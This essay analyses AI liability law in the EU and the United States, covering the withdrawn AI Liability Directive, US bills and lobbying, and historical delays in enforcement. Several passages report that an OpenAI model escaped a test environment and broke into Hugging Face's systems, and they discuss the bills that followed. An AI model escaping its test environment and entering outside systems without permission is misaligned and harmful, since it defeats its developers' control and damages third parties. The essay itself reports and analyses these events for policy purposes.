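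Each member country must also write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five that had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the fall. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so those in late countries may have to rely on the old national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

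### The withdrawal

The AI Liability Directive needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. In 2024 the Commission's staff updated the proposal to match the final AI Act (European Commission, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela repeated that explanation to Parliament on October 22, 2026, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the withdrawal to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Both explanations may be true, but neither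 shows that victims could prove their claims after all.

Businesses warned in the consultation that broad liability would limit innovation, and center-right members of Parliament now make a similar argument. Arba Kokalari of Sweden said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. But parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, and Kokalari helped lead Parliament's work on the package that delayed a core part of it.

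Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers. Her comparison works better as an argument for the product liability law the EU has already passed. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, objected more precisely that a company can be fined under the act without compensating anyone it harmed. The European Commission had made the same point in 2022, writing that the act's safety requirements would not compensate injured people. Síkela nevertheless cited the AI Act as one of the laws that already cover parts of the problem.

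### Missing evidence and missing law

The gap in existing law was mostly in how victims could prove their claims. The Commission's proposal supports this conclusion, because it kept each country's definitions of fault, causation and damage and changed only how victims could prove these elements. It also noted that national courts already used similar tools. Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* treats AI's opacity and unpredictability as serious legal difficulties, but likewise recommends targeted procedural safeguards, such as good documentation, built on established law. The main doubt about the substance of the law was whether software counted as a product, and the 2024 directive resolves it.

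The problem of proof comes from disclosure rules as well as from AI. An American plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand a company's internal records. Courts in some European countries have much less power to order disclosure, so an opaque system gives its developer more protection there. For someone who can't afford an expert, having a claim that is impossible to prove is no better than having none. But a court can deal with missing evidence by ordering a company to hand over its records, without anyone having to create a new duty.

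The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the new product liability directive doesn't cover. The rejected engineer can't use it because she lost pay, not health or property. Neither can someone whose AI agent wastes their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its agent, and that the product liability directive makes sellers of agents liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. A patient whose hospital used a sound AI system carelessly would have to sue the hospital under national fault rules. All of them can still sue under national law, as two Munich publishers did when they won an injunction over Google's AI summaries, but without the help the withdrawn directive would have given them.

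If an AI model escaped from a test and damaged a European company's systems, as an OpenAI system did to Hugging Face, the company could not use the product liability law, which protects only people. The developer could also argue that it had never put the model on the market. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that these incidents have revived the debate over AI liability in Brussels. Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers the testing and development of AI as well as its sale.

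## Lobbying over AI liability in the United States

In Brussels, the people who said existing law fell short mostly wanted to help victims. In the United States, trade and free-market groups argue that existing law already covers AI, often to persuade legislators not to add to it. But some supporters of stricter liability also think existing law applies, so people's views of current law don't reliably show what they want Congress to do.

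### Who says existing law is enough

ACT | The App Association, a trade group that represents app developers, sought comments until January 2026 on an outline titled *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*. The outline lists dozens of laws that already bind companies that make or use AI. For example, an employer can be liable under disability law if its hiring software screens out disabled applicants, even if it delegated the decision to an algorithm. ACT also accepts that a producer may face product liability if a product containing AI behaves unpredictably and injures someone. This is a notable concession from an industry group because defendants in AI cases often argue that unpredictability should excuse them from liability.

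The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes the regulators' 2023 statement that existing law has no AI exemption. The regulators meant it as a warning to companies, but Cato uses it to argue against writing new rules and to reassure people who fear that blocking state AI laws would leave nothing in their place. Cato also worries that officials will apply general laws to AI too zealously. It suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which a government suspends some existing rules for participating companies, usually for a limited time.

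In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Lyons (2025) argues that someone who loses a job because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. He also argues that special liability for AI would discourage companies from using tools that might be fairer than people, and would favor large firms that can afford audits and lawyers. He prefers Utah's approach, under which a company can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI.

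Lyons is right that the harm is the same, but it may be harder to prove. A lawyer can question a supervisor under oath about why he rejected someone, but can't question a model that way. Lyons's main example, Colorado's 2024 AI law, also has little to do with compensation. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it. Utah's rule is itself a law about AI, which suggests that Lyons's real objection is to extra duties.

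Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and that state tort law and the FTC Act could hold AI companies accountable. He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), which would mean that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

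Some campaigners for new liability go further and say that victims have almost no legal recourse. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* says consumers have "no clear path to accountability" when AI products harm them. The bill it supports dates from September 2025. Four months earlier, a Florida judge had let Megan Garcia's negligence and product liability claims against Character Technologies proceed, so victims already had a path, though an uncertain and expensive one.

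### What companies tell legislators and judges

Critics accuse the industry of telling legislators that existing law covers AI while telling judges that it doesn't. But ACT, Cato and Lyons are not defendants, and their statements don't commit OpenAI or Character Technologies to anything. Even a single company could consistently say that existing law covers AI and deny that it is liable under that law, just as a driver can agree that negligence law governs driving and deny having driven carelessly. When OpenAI argues that a user ignored its terms or that nobody could have foreseen a shooting, it is disputing liability under ordinary law.

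The argument that ChatGPT is a service is also compatible with the view that existing law applies, but if courts accepted it, that law would be less useful to victims. ACT lists strict product liability among the rules that bind AI producers. If courts decide that chatbots are services, that rule will not help most people harmed by a conversation, and a legislator who relied on ACT's list will have overestimated how well the law protects them.

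The conflict is sharpest when a company argues that it cannot be held liable at all. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment defeated every claim in Garcia's suit. That argument was consistent with saying that existing law applies, because the Constitution is existing law. But a company would be misleading Congress if it gave assurances that current law protects victims and then argued in court that current law prevents them from suing. A legislator could test such an assurance by asking the company which claims would remain if all its defenses succeeded.

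The largest developers have sought a role in shaping new federal law. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Roll Call that the company would work on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This power could prevent injuries, but it would not compensate people who had already been hurt. Anthropic said the draft contained "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and argues that it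 might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

### Three attempts to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation" that limited, restricted or otherwise regulated AI models and systems. Taken alone, that wording might have blocked a negligence suit over a chatbot.

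The moratorium's text would probably have protected ordinary tort law. It exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions. The Supreme Court had also narrowly interpreted very similar wording in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). In that case, a man sued an engine manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard after a boat's propeller struck his wife, who died. The federal boat safety statute displaced any state "law or regulation" that differed from federal standards. The Court held that this phrase referred to statutes and regulations, not to claims under judge-made law, so his suit could proceed.

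The House moratorium text covered every law that regulated AI, except those it exempted. Cato describes the moratorium proposals more narrowly, as covering only laws whose primary purpose is to regulate AI. Under the House text, an AI company could have argued that a verdict treated its model more harshly than ordinary software and so was not exempt. Even if that argument failed, it would have made the victim's case longer and more expensive.

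The moratorium would have had a much clearer effect on liability laws written for AI. Herbosch expects it would have displaced several state proposals, including a Rhode Island bill to make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. California's Assembly Bill 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, might also have been vulnerable. He adds that leaving liability to judges would not have settled what counts as reasonable care in building an AI system, or how to prove that a careless design caused an injury. Courts could answer these questions over time, but he doubts they have the technical expertise or can move quickly enough. He concedes that regulators may have the same problems.

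Senate leaders softened the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money, but on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, one of its main supporters, called again for a moratorium that September, and an attempt to attach one to the annual defense bill failed later in the year.

President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as burdening interstate commerce or conflicting with existing federal rules. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws and threatened some of those states' broadband funds. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Murphy's office, announces the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to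 undo the order. The word "moratorium" overstates the order's effect, because a president can't suspend a state's law by executive order. Each law stays in force unless a court blocks it, the state repeals it or Congress overrides it.

The executive order targeted state AI laws and did not mention ordinary negligence. It could still affect tort cases if the task force persuaded a court to strike down a statute that helped plaintiffs.

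In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed undue burdens, but to let states enforce general laws against AI companies, including laws on fraud and consumer protection. It also recommended that states not be allowed to penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Congress would have to decide when it wrote the bill whether "penalize" included damages or meant only fines. If it included damages, the widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting could lose her claim, although she relies on ordinary tort law.

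| Proposal or order | Effect on ordinary tort law | Effect on state laws written for AI |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Probably none, though companies could have disputed this | No enforcement for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Federal lawsuits and threats to funding |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Mostly preserved, with possible protection for developers when others misuse a model | Congress would override burdensome laws |

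### Bills that would limit liability

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. In return, Herbosch explains, developers would have to meet transparency and documentation requirements.

Suppose a radiologist relies on an AI system that misses a tumor. The patient's losses total $5 million, and the radiologist has $1 million of insurance. Currently, the patient can sue the radiologist for malpractice and also try to show that the AI system was defective. With the immunity, the patient could sue only the radiologist and might never collect the other $4 million.

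The best argument for the RISE Act is that a radiologist can examine the scan and the developer can't. Similarly, under drug law, a manufacturer that properly warns doctors generally doesn't have to warn each patient, but it remains liable for a defective drug. The argument also gets weaker as AI improves, because a doctor who is less accurate than the system can't do much to check it.

In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill to protect developers of advanced models from liability for catastrophes, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The bill would protect a developer that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's support for the bill is better evidence of inconsistency than anything the company has argued in court, because developers would need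 this protection only if they could otherwise be held liable. The Price-Anderson Act also limited liability for nuclear accidents, but it guaranteed a fund for victims, which the Illinois bill did not.

California's Senate Bill 813, another proposal that Herbosch discusses, would give companies a milder form of protection by letting them use an approved safety certificate as evidence that they had been careful. A victim could still win by showing that the company had been careless despite the certificate, so the protection would depend on how much weight juries gave the certificate.

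### Bills that would add liability

The AI LEAD Act is the most direct attempt to settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General bring product liability claims under federal law. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the claims would cover defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous products. A company that only uses an AI system could be liable in some circumstances, such as when it had substantially modified the system. The bill also deals with "unconscionable" contract terms that limit liability.

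Hawley argues for the bill by treating AI as an ordinary product. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, he points out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and asks why AI should be different. The comparison omits that courts readily treat a toy as a product but disagree about whether software is one. The bill would remove that uncertainty without creating a new kind of liability. It would override state law only where the two conflict, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, which would leave room for stricter state rules.

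Hawley has also worked with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill that would let people sue over the use of their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI (*Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, Senator Hawley's office). In California, Senate Bill 1047 would have created a liability regime for certain high-risk models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly out of concern about innovation.

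### After AI agents broke into outside systems

Supporters of new liability gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Within days, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to do so in an emergency (Representative Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the breach of Hugging Face (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan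 moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

On September 30 Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where he summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). That slogan describes strict liability, but his proposal is narrower. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by the next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

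*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. An operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack but failed to take reasonable precautions.

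The bill would address a problem Ohm raised at the hearing, the difficulty of proving intent under the hacking law. Leading developers test their models' hacking skills, so they could hardly deny knowing about them. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on whether their precautions were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence suit. The bill would mainly give people seeking damages an additional federal claim, but it would change much more for executives, because failing to take reasonable care is rarely a crime.

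By then, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already used existing law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. It filed the suit on September 29 under California's computer-access law. Rather than damages, it wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

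Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were less eager to regulate. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Their argument would apply to almost any cost that Congress might impose on AI companies, whether or not existing law has a gap. The day before the hearing, AI executives had gone to the White House and signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". A victim can't sue over a broken moral obligation, but a company that publicly promised safeguards and didn't provide them could face a deception claim.

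Two later proposals focus on people who never chose to use the AI system that harmed them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, which has no contract with the developer and may be unable to show that anyone meant to break in. The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months and that it would not override stronger state laws. Congress had not passed either proposal by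 early December 2026.

### Campaign money

The AI industry has copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's campaign group. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, one of Fairshake's main funders, joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others in starting Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. The group supports a national AI framework that would replace differing state rules. Meta set up separate groups to spend on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

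Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The group's advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company, on the grounds that Palantir's software helped immigration authorities deport people. Like Fairshake's advertisements, they contained little about the policy the donors wanted to change.

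This spending is hard to connect to any decision on liability. The Senate rejected the moratorium nearly two months before Leading the Future was announced, so the group's money can't explain that vote, and the defeat may have encouraged the donors to organize. Molly White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* counts the AI industry among the losers of the November 2026 elections. Donations also aren't evidence that companies think existing law fails to cover AI, since a company that expects to lose under existing law has an even better reason to pay for a change.

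### AI exceptionalism in the scholarly debate

Herbosch sees two main problems with treating AI as legally exceptional. First, it can make people seem less responsible than they are, since they can usually learn a system's limits and guard against them. He argues that a system's opacity should not excuse the people who chose to use it. Second, it can lead reformers to ignore the compromises already built into existing law. Negligence law, for example, weighs the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of preventing it, so a very accurate system may need less human supervision than a poor one. A statute that sets separate requirements for accuracy and supervision can lose that flexibility.

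Herbosch also criticizes scholars for attributing the abilities of imagined future systems to present ones. This criticism is fair for much of the earlier literature, but it applies less well to the bills of autumn 2026, which respond to actual break-ins. He accepts that modest exceptionalism can be useful when it exposes a particular gap and leads to a limited fix. An amendment to the intent requirement in hacking law could qualify, but a new liability system for everything called AI would not.

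Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) are harsher critics. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, they argue that "AI" is a vague label for many different technologies, and that treating them as a single, unprecedented thing helps companies avoid ordinary obligations. Their main legal example is the Hugging Face breach. In their view, talk of "rogue" autonomous agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of its software, when the familiar rules on cybersecurity and product safety should have applied.

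The example supports only part of the argument. Talk of rogue agents may well have drawn attention away from how OpenAI had set up its test. But it also prompted senators to propose holding developers liable for what their agents do, rather than shielding them. Describing an agent as autonomous is not a legal defense, and California has barred defendants from using it as one. Stronger evidence would be a victim who gave up a claim or a regulator who closed a case because of how a company had described its technology.

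Luccioni and LaCroix also warn that fear of AI can lead to expensive licensing rules that keep smaller competitors out. Lyons makes much the same argument about AI-specific liability, although he wants to protect AI's growth and Luccioni and LaCroix criticize the industry.

Critics of the industry can also exaggerate the gap in the law. Luccioni and LaCroix write that "there is no regulation that enforces the accountability" of AI developers for the harm their models do. They later say that AI companies are, or should be, subject to the same laws as other companies, including negligence and consumer protection law, and they cite the wrongful death suits against OpenAI. The two statements are compatible if "regulation" means a statute specifically for AI developers, but a reader who sees only the first could easily conclude that nobody can sue. Someone harmed by a chatbot who believed this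 could wait for Congress to act and miss the deadline for filing a valid claim.

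## Whether claims of novelty delayed enforcement

People who believe that no law covers AI may sue late or not at all, and officials who share that belief may delay enforcement. The same could have happened with railroads, websites and ride-hailing apps. One way to check is to measure the enforcement lag, the time between the first documented harm from a technology and the first enforcement action or finding of liability. The table gives dates for ten kinds of harm. It includes asbestos and cigarettes because their makers avoided liability for decades without relying on a claim of legal novelty.

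| Harm | Mass use | First documented harm | First enforcement action | First finding of liability | Main source of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad workers hurt by coworkers, U.S. | 1830s | By 1837 | Suit decided in 1842 | Barred until repeal, in 1908 under federal law | Courts |
| Car accidents, U.S. | About 1912 | By 1905 | Conviction by 1907 | 1916, against a manufacturer | Courts |
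| Libel by users of online services, U.S. | Mid-1990s | By 1991 | Suit decided in 1991 | May 1995, barred from February 1996 | Statute |
| Misuse of personal data by websites, U.S. | Mid-1990s | By 1998 | August 1998 | None, GeoCities settled | Regulator |
| Unlicensed ride-hailing, California | About 2013 | By December 2013 | October 2010 | Fines in November 2012 | None, the regulator acted first |
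| Token sales, U.S. | 2017 | By 2016 | After a July 2017 warning | By 2020 | Regulator |
| Facial recognition at Rite Aid, U.S. | 2012 to 2020 | 2012 to 2020 | December 2023 | None, Rite Aid settled | Regulator, because of secrecy |
| Deaths linked to chatbots, U.S. | Late 2022 | By February 2024 | By May 2025 | None, *Garcia* settled in January 2026 | Courts |
| Asbestos disease, UK and U.S. | After 1878 | 1898 or the late 1920s | British regulations of 1931 | 1973, in the U.S. | Regulators and courts |
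| Disease from smoking, U.S. | By the 1940s | By the mid-1950s | Suit in 1954 | 1988, overturned, then 1996 | Courts |

The dates of rulings and statutes are reliable, but the other dates are approximate. The date of mass use could shift by several years, depending on how many users count as mass use. "By" marks the latest possible date of the first harm, and someone was probably hurt earlier. A blank under liability doesn't mean that nobody paid, because a settlement ends a case without a finding.

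The date of the first harm from asbestos is the most disputed. Commercial mining began in 1878, and by 1898 British factory inspectors ranked asbestos among the four most serious workplace dusts, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes one of those inspectors, Lucy Deane, who called its effects injurious that year. *Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 regulations, objects that such quotations rely on hindsight and that there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s. Using the late 1920s instead of 1898 shortens the lag by about thirty years.

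### What would count as evidence

A claim of legal novelty delayed enforcement if a court or an official would have acted sooner without it. The best direct evidence is a decision that cites novelty as the reason for the delay.

A New Zealand case comes close to showing that a claim of novelty delayed enforcement. In 2018 the health ministry prosecuted a tobacco company for selling heated tobacco products, under a 1990 law that banned tobacco for chewing or "any other oral use (other than smoking)". The company argued that the law was never meant to cover products that produce an aerosol, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. *An analysis of e-cigarette policy action, inaction and industry influence* reports that shops could then sell e-cigarettes with no minimum age and few limits on marketing. The company's argument worked because the law named particular uses of tobacco, and a general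 duty to take reasonable care would have been much harder to escape.

Few judges or officials explain a delay so clearly. The next best evidence comes from similar cases in which the claim of novelty, or the response to it, differed.

### Uber in three legal systems

Uber argued in California, Spain and Britain that it supplied only software. If that argument alone could cause a long delay, enforcement should have been delayed by a similar amount in all three places.

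Claims of novelty did not delay enforcement. In Spain, a judge's order ended UberPop within months, while in California Uber kept operating despite the regulator's 2010 order and got a new kind of license three years later. The outcomes differed because the order was enforced in Spain but not in California.

The drivers' cases against Uber also diverged. British drivers brought claims in 2015 and won the next year. Californian drivers sued in 2013 and never got a final ruling on their status, mostly because of arbitration agreements and settlements. Uber's claim to be a booking agent helped it keep the British case going through three appeals, until 2021. That claim partly explains the five-year delay, although a company with an ordinary defense could have appealed as often.

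The countries' employment laws differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how many months the claim added. It does show that the claim alone did not determine the delay.

### The FTC and two technologies

The FTC applied the same statute to websites and AI, although government leaders took opposite views of novelty. In 1997 the White House cited the internet's "unique qualities" as a reason to go slowly. In 2023 the FTC's chair said that the law had no exemption for AI.

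The timing of FTC cases does not support a conclusion about whether belief in novelty slowed enforcement. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case 13 months after the White House paper. It brought the Rite Aid case eight months after the 2023 statement, and its sweep of AI companies came 17 months after that statement. If officials' belief in novelty controlled their speed, the FTC should have moved much faster on AI, but the differences are too small to show either way, and the starting points are somewhat arbitrary.

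In both periods, the FTC readily pursued companies that broke promises or exaggerated, but hesitated when a case required a new duty. Its largest retreats, in 2001 and 2025, followed changes of administration. The commissioners who canceled the order against Rytr in 2025 mentioned that the industry was young, but they would probably have canceled it anyway, because they thought Rytr had broken no law.

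### Asbestos and cigarettes

Clarence Borel, an American insulation worker, developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer, after 33 years around asbestos. In an opinion by Wisdom (1973) on a manufacturer's duty to warn such workers, the appeals court held several manufacturers strictly liable because they had neither tested their products nor used scientific knowledge about the danger. That knowledge had been public for over 30 years, according to *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), a summary by the legal publisher ELR.

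Part of that wait was for the law to change, because American courts adopted strict product liability only in the 1960s. But officials had missed earlier chances to prevent the disease. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* quotes Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of British factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed". Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's warning.

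Smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes how the companies defeated two waves of suits by making them as expensive as possible and never offering to settle. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the family of Rose Cipollone, but an appeals court overturned the award and the family dropped the case. The U.S. health department's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* identifies Grady Carter's verdict as the first that a tobacco company paid. He won $750,000 in 1996 and received the money in 2001. The department says he sued in 1991, but CBS News' *Florida Court Rules For Ex-Smoker* gives the year as 1995.

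A Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a disease caused by smoking ever sued, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. If each person who sued had won $1 million, the companies would have paid about $36 per sick smoker. The jury tried to correct this by multiplying $1 million by 28,000 and awarding $28 billion in punitive damages against Philip Morris. The judge cut that to $28 million, and a second jury set the figure at $13.8 million. Companies can therefore face very little liability when almost nobody sues, even if the law is settled.

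Better evidence changed the results of tobacco lawsuits. A Minnesota case that began in 1994 made public millions of pages of internal documents showing that the industry had concealed the dangers of smoking. A Florida jury found in 1999 that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, and individual smokers could later rely on many of its findings. Those smokers won 71 of the 105 trials held from 2009 to 2013, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*.

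These histories show that defendants can delay paying for decades without claiming legal novelty, but not that such claims are harmless. Some of the difference between the delays comes from biology rather than law, because asbestos disease and lung cancer take many years to develop, whereas a pedestrian hit by a car knows at once who did it.

### Other causes of delay

Immunity had the clearest effect, because Section 230 ended a kind of liability that a New York court had imposed months earlier. But immunity is only partly an alternative to novelty as an explanation, since claims of novelty helped produce the statute that blocked the suits.

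**Secrecy and problems of proof** explain much of the delay in the Rite Aid and tobacco cases, and probably some of the delay over chatbots, whose conversations are private. These problems can also make a claim of novelty more persuasive, because a company that says nobody could have predicted its system's behavior is hard to contradict if only the company has the records.

**Political pressure** can hold back regulation with or without a claim of novelty. Americans first proposed cigarette warning labels in 1957, but Congress did not require them until 1965. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* reports that the tobacco industry persuaded lawmakers to replace a proposed warning about cancer, heart disease and death with the statement that smoking "may be hazardous", and to prohibit state and local rules on labels and advertising. Rabin (2015) writes that political support for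 the industry, particularly in Congress, held back significant federal regulation of tobacco. Uber and the crypto industry also used politics to gain some of what they had failed to win in court.

Arbitration clauses slowed the Californian drivers' lawsuits, and small budgets limit how many cases an agency can bring. Neither cause of delay depends on a technology being new, though budgets don't explain the FTC's reversals.

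### The claims nobody remembers

Comparing famous disputes exaggerates how often novelty causes trouble, because people forget most failed claims. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) retells a story about a Vermont justice of the peace who said he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. The story survives because the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked that argument. Many similar arguments must have failed without a famous judge drawing attention to them.

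Most rows in the table above were included because of a dispute, so the table overstates how often new technologies lead to long delays in enforcement. Suppose 100 new technologies injure people, courts handle 90 of them without difficulty, and five of the other ten lead to long delays. Someone who reads only about the ten disputes will conclude that half of new technologies lead to long delays, when the true share is 5%.

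Selection bias can also hide successful claims of novelty, because there is no court file when such a claim discourages someone from suing. The bias can therefore lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the effect of these claims, and reading more judgments cannot correct it.

*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* makes a related criticism of scholars who stress how new the platform economy is. It calls their work ahistorical because many earlier innovations briefly disrupted existing businesses.

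To measure delay reliably, researchers would start with a list of technologies compiled by someone who did not know which ones had caused legal trouble. They would date the first harm and the first enforcement action for each, then compare the delays for technologies whose makers claimed novelty with the delays for those whose makers did not. David Ardia's study of Section 230 rulings is narrower. It shows how long one argument took in court after a victim had sued, not how long victims waited to sue.

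### Does law inevitably fall behind?

The pacing problem, an idea closely associated with the legal scholar Gary Marchant, offers a simpler explanation for late enforcement. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Vigilance in a Changing World* (2019) summarizes it as a mismatch between fast economic and technological development and slow legal institutions, but also blames the strategic behavior of companies. A legislature can respond to that behavior, for example by raising penalties, but can do little about an inevitable lag.

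Bennett Moses criticizes the image of a race because it treats law and technology as if each had a measurable position on the same track. It also hides four different problems:

- A new activity may need a rule of its own.
- Lawyers may be unsure how an old rule applies.
- An old rule may cover too much or too little.
- An old rule may depend on an assumption that is no longer true.

A court can clear up an uncertain rule in the next lawsuit, but a legislature may take years to broaden a statute that covers too little.

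Uncertainty can also favor a defendant without delaying enforcement. When trains injured animals in nineteenth-century Illinois, judges had to decide whether a railroad line was more like a highway or private property. In one case the state supreme court treated the line as a public thoroughfare, which helped the railroad argue that it did not have to build a fence. In a later case the court treated the line as private property, and the railroad won again.

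Bennett Moses accepts part of the pacing thesis, because careful drafting can reduce ordinary vagueness but can't remove uncertainty about inventions that nobody foresaw. Crootof and Ard reject more of the thesis and call regulatory lags the exception, arguing that most existing law applies to most new technologies. Their reasoning is sound for general duties such as negligence, but they don't count cases to support it.

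*Does Technology Drive Law* (Jones, 2017) tests technological exceptionalism by comparing how different countries treated the same invention. If a technology's features drive legal change, countries should each apply their old law, find it inadequate, and change it in similar ways.

With drones, by contrast, American regulators prohibited commercial use until they had written rules, and three states imposed moratoriums. On privacy, Britain added drones to its existing code for surveillance cameras, and Germany applied its existing laws on data protection and people's images. The United States had no general data protection law, so drones with cameras raised more new legal questions there.

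Jones finds a similar split over the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it, while Canada's supreme court refused one in 2002 under a statute with almost identical wording. Countries have also split over platforms' liability for unlawful posts. Section 230 generally protects platforms in the United States, while other countries have held them liable once they know about the posts.

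These comparisons are good evidence against the idea that a technology determines its own law. Jones's broader conclusion, that no technology has ever been exceptional, is harder to accept. Calo's definition refers to an existing balance of values, so a drone could require major legal changes in a country without privacy law and none in Germany. Kaminski explains the variation better, arguing that a feature of a technology disrupts law only where the law has made that feature important. Jones also argues that exceptionalism could never occur because technology always includes the ways people use it, but this makes the theory false by definition, so the comparisons would not be needed to refute it.

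The drone example also shows that novelty can delay an industry rather than the people it harms. American drone makers complained that they were losing their lead over foreign competitors because of the wait for rules.

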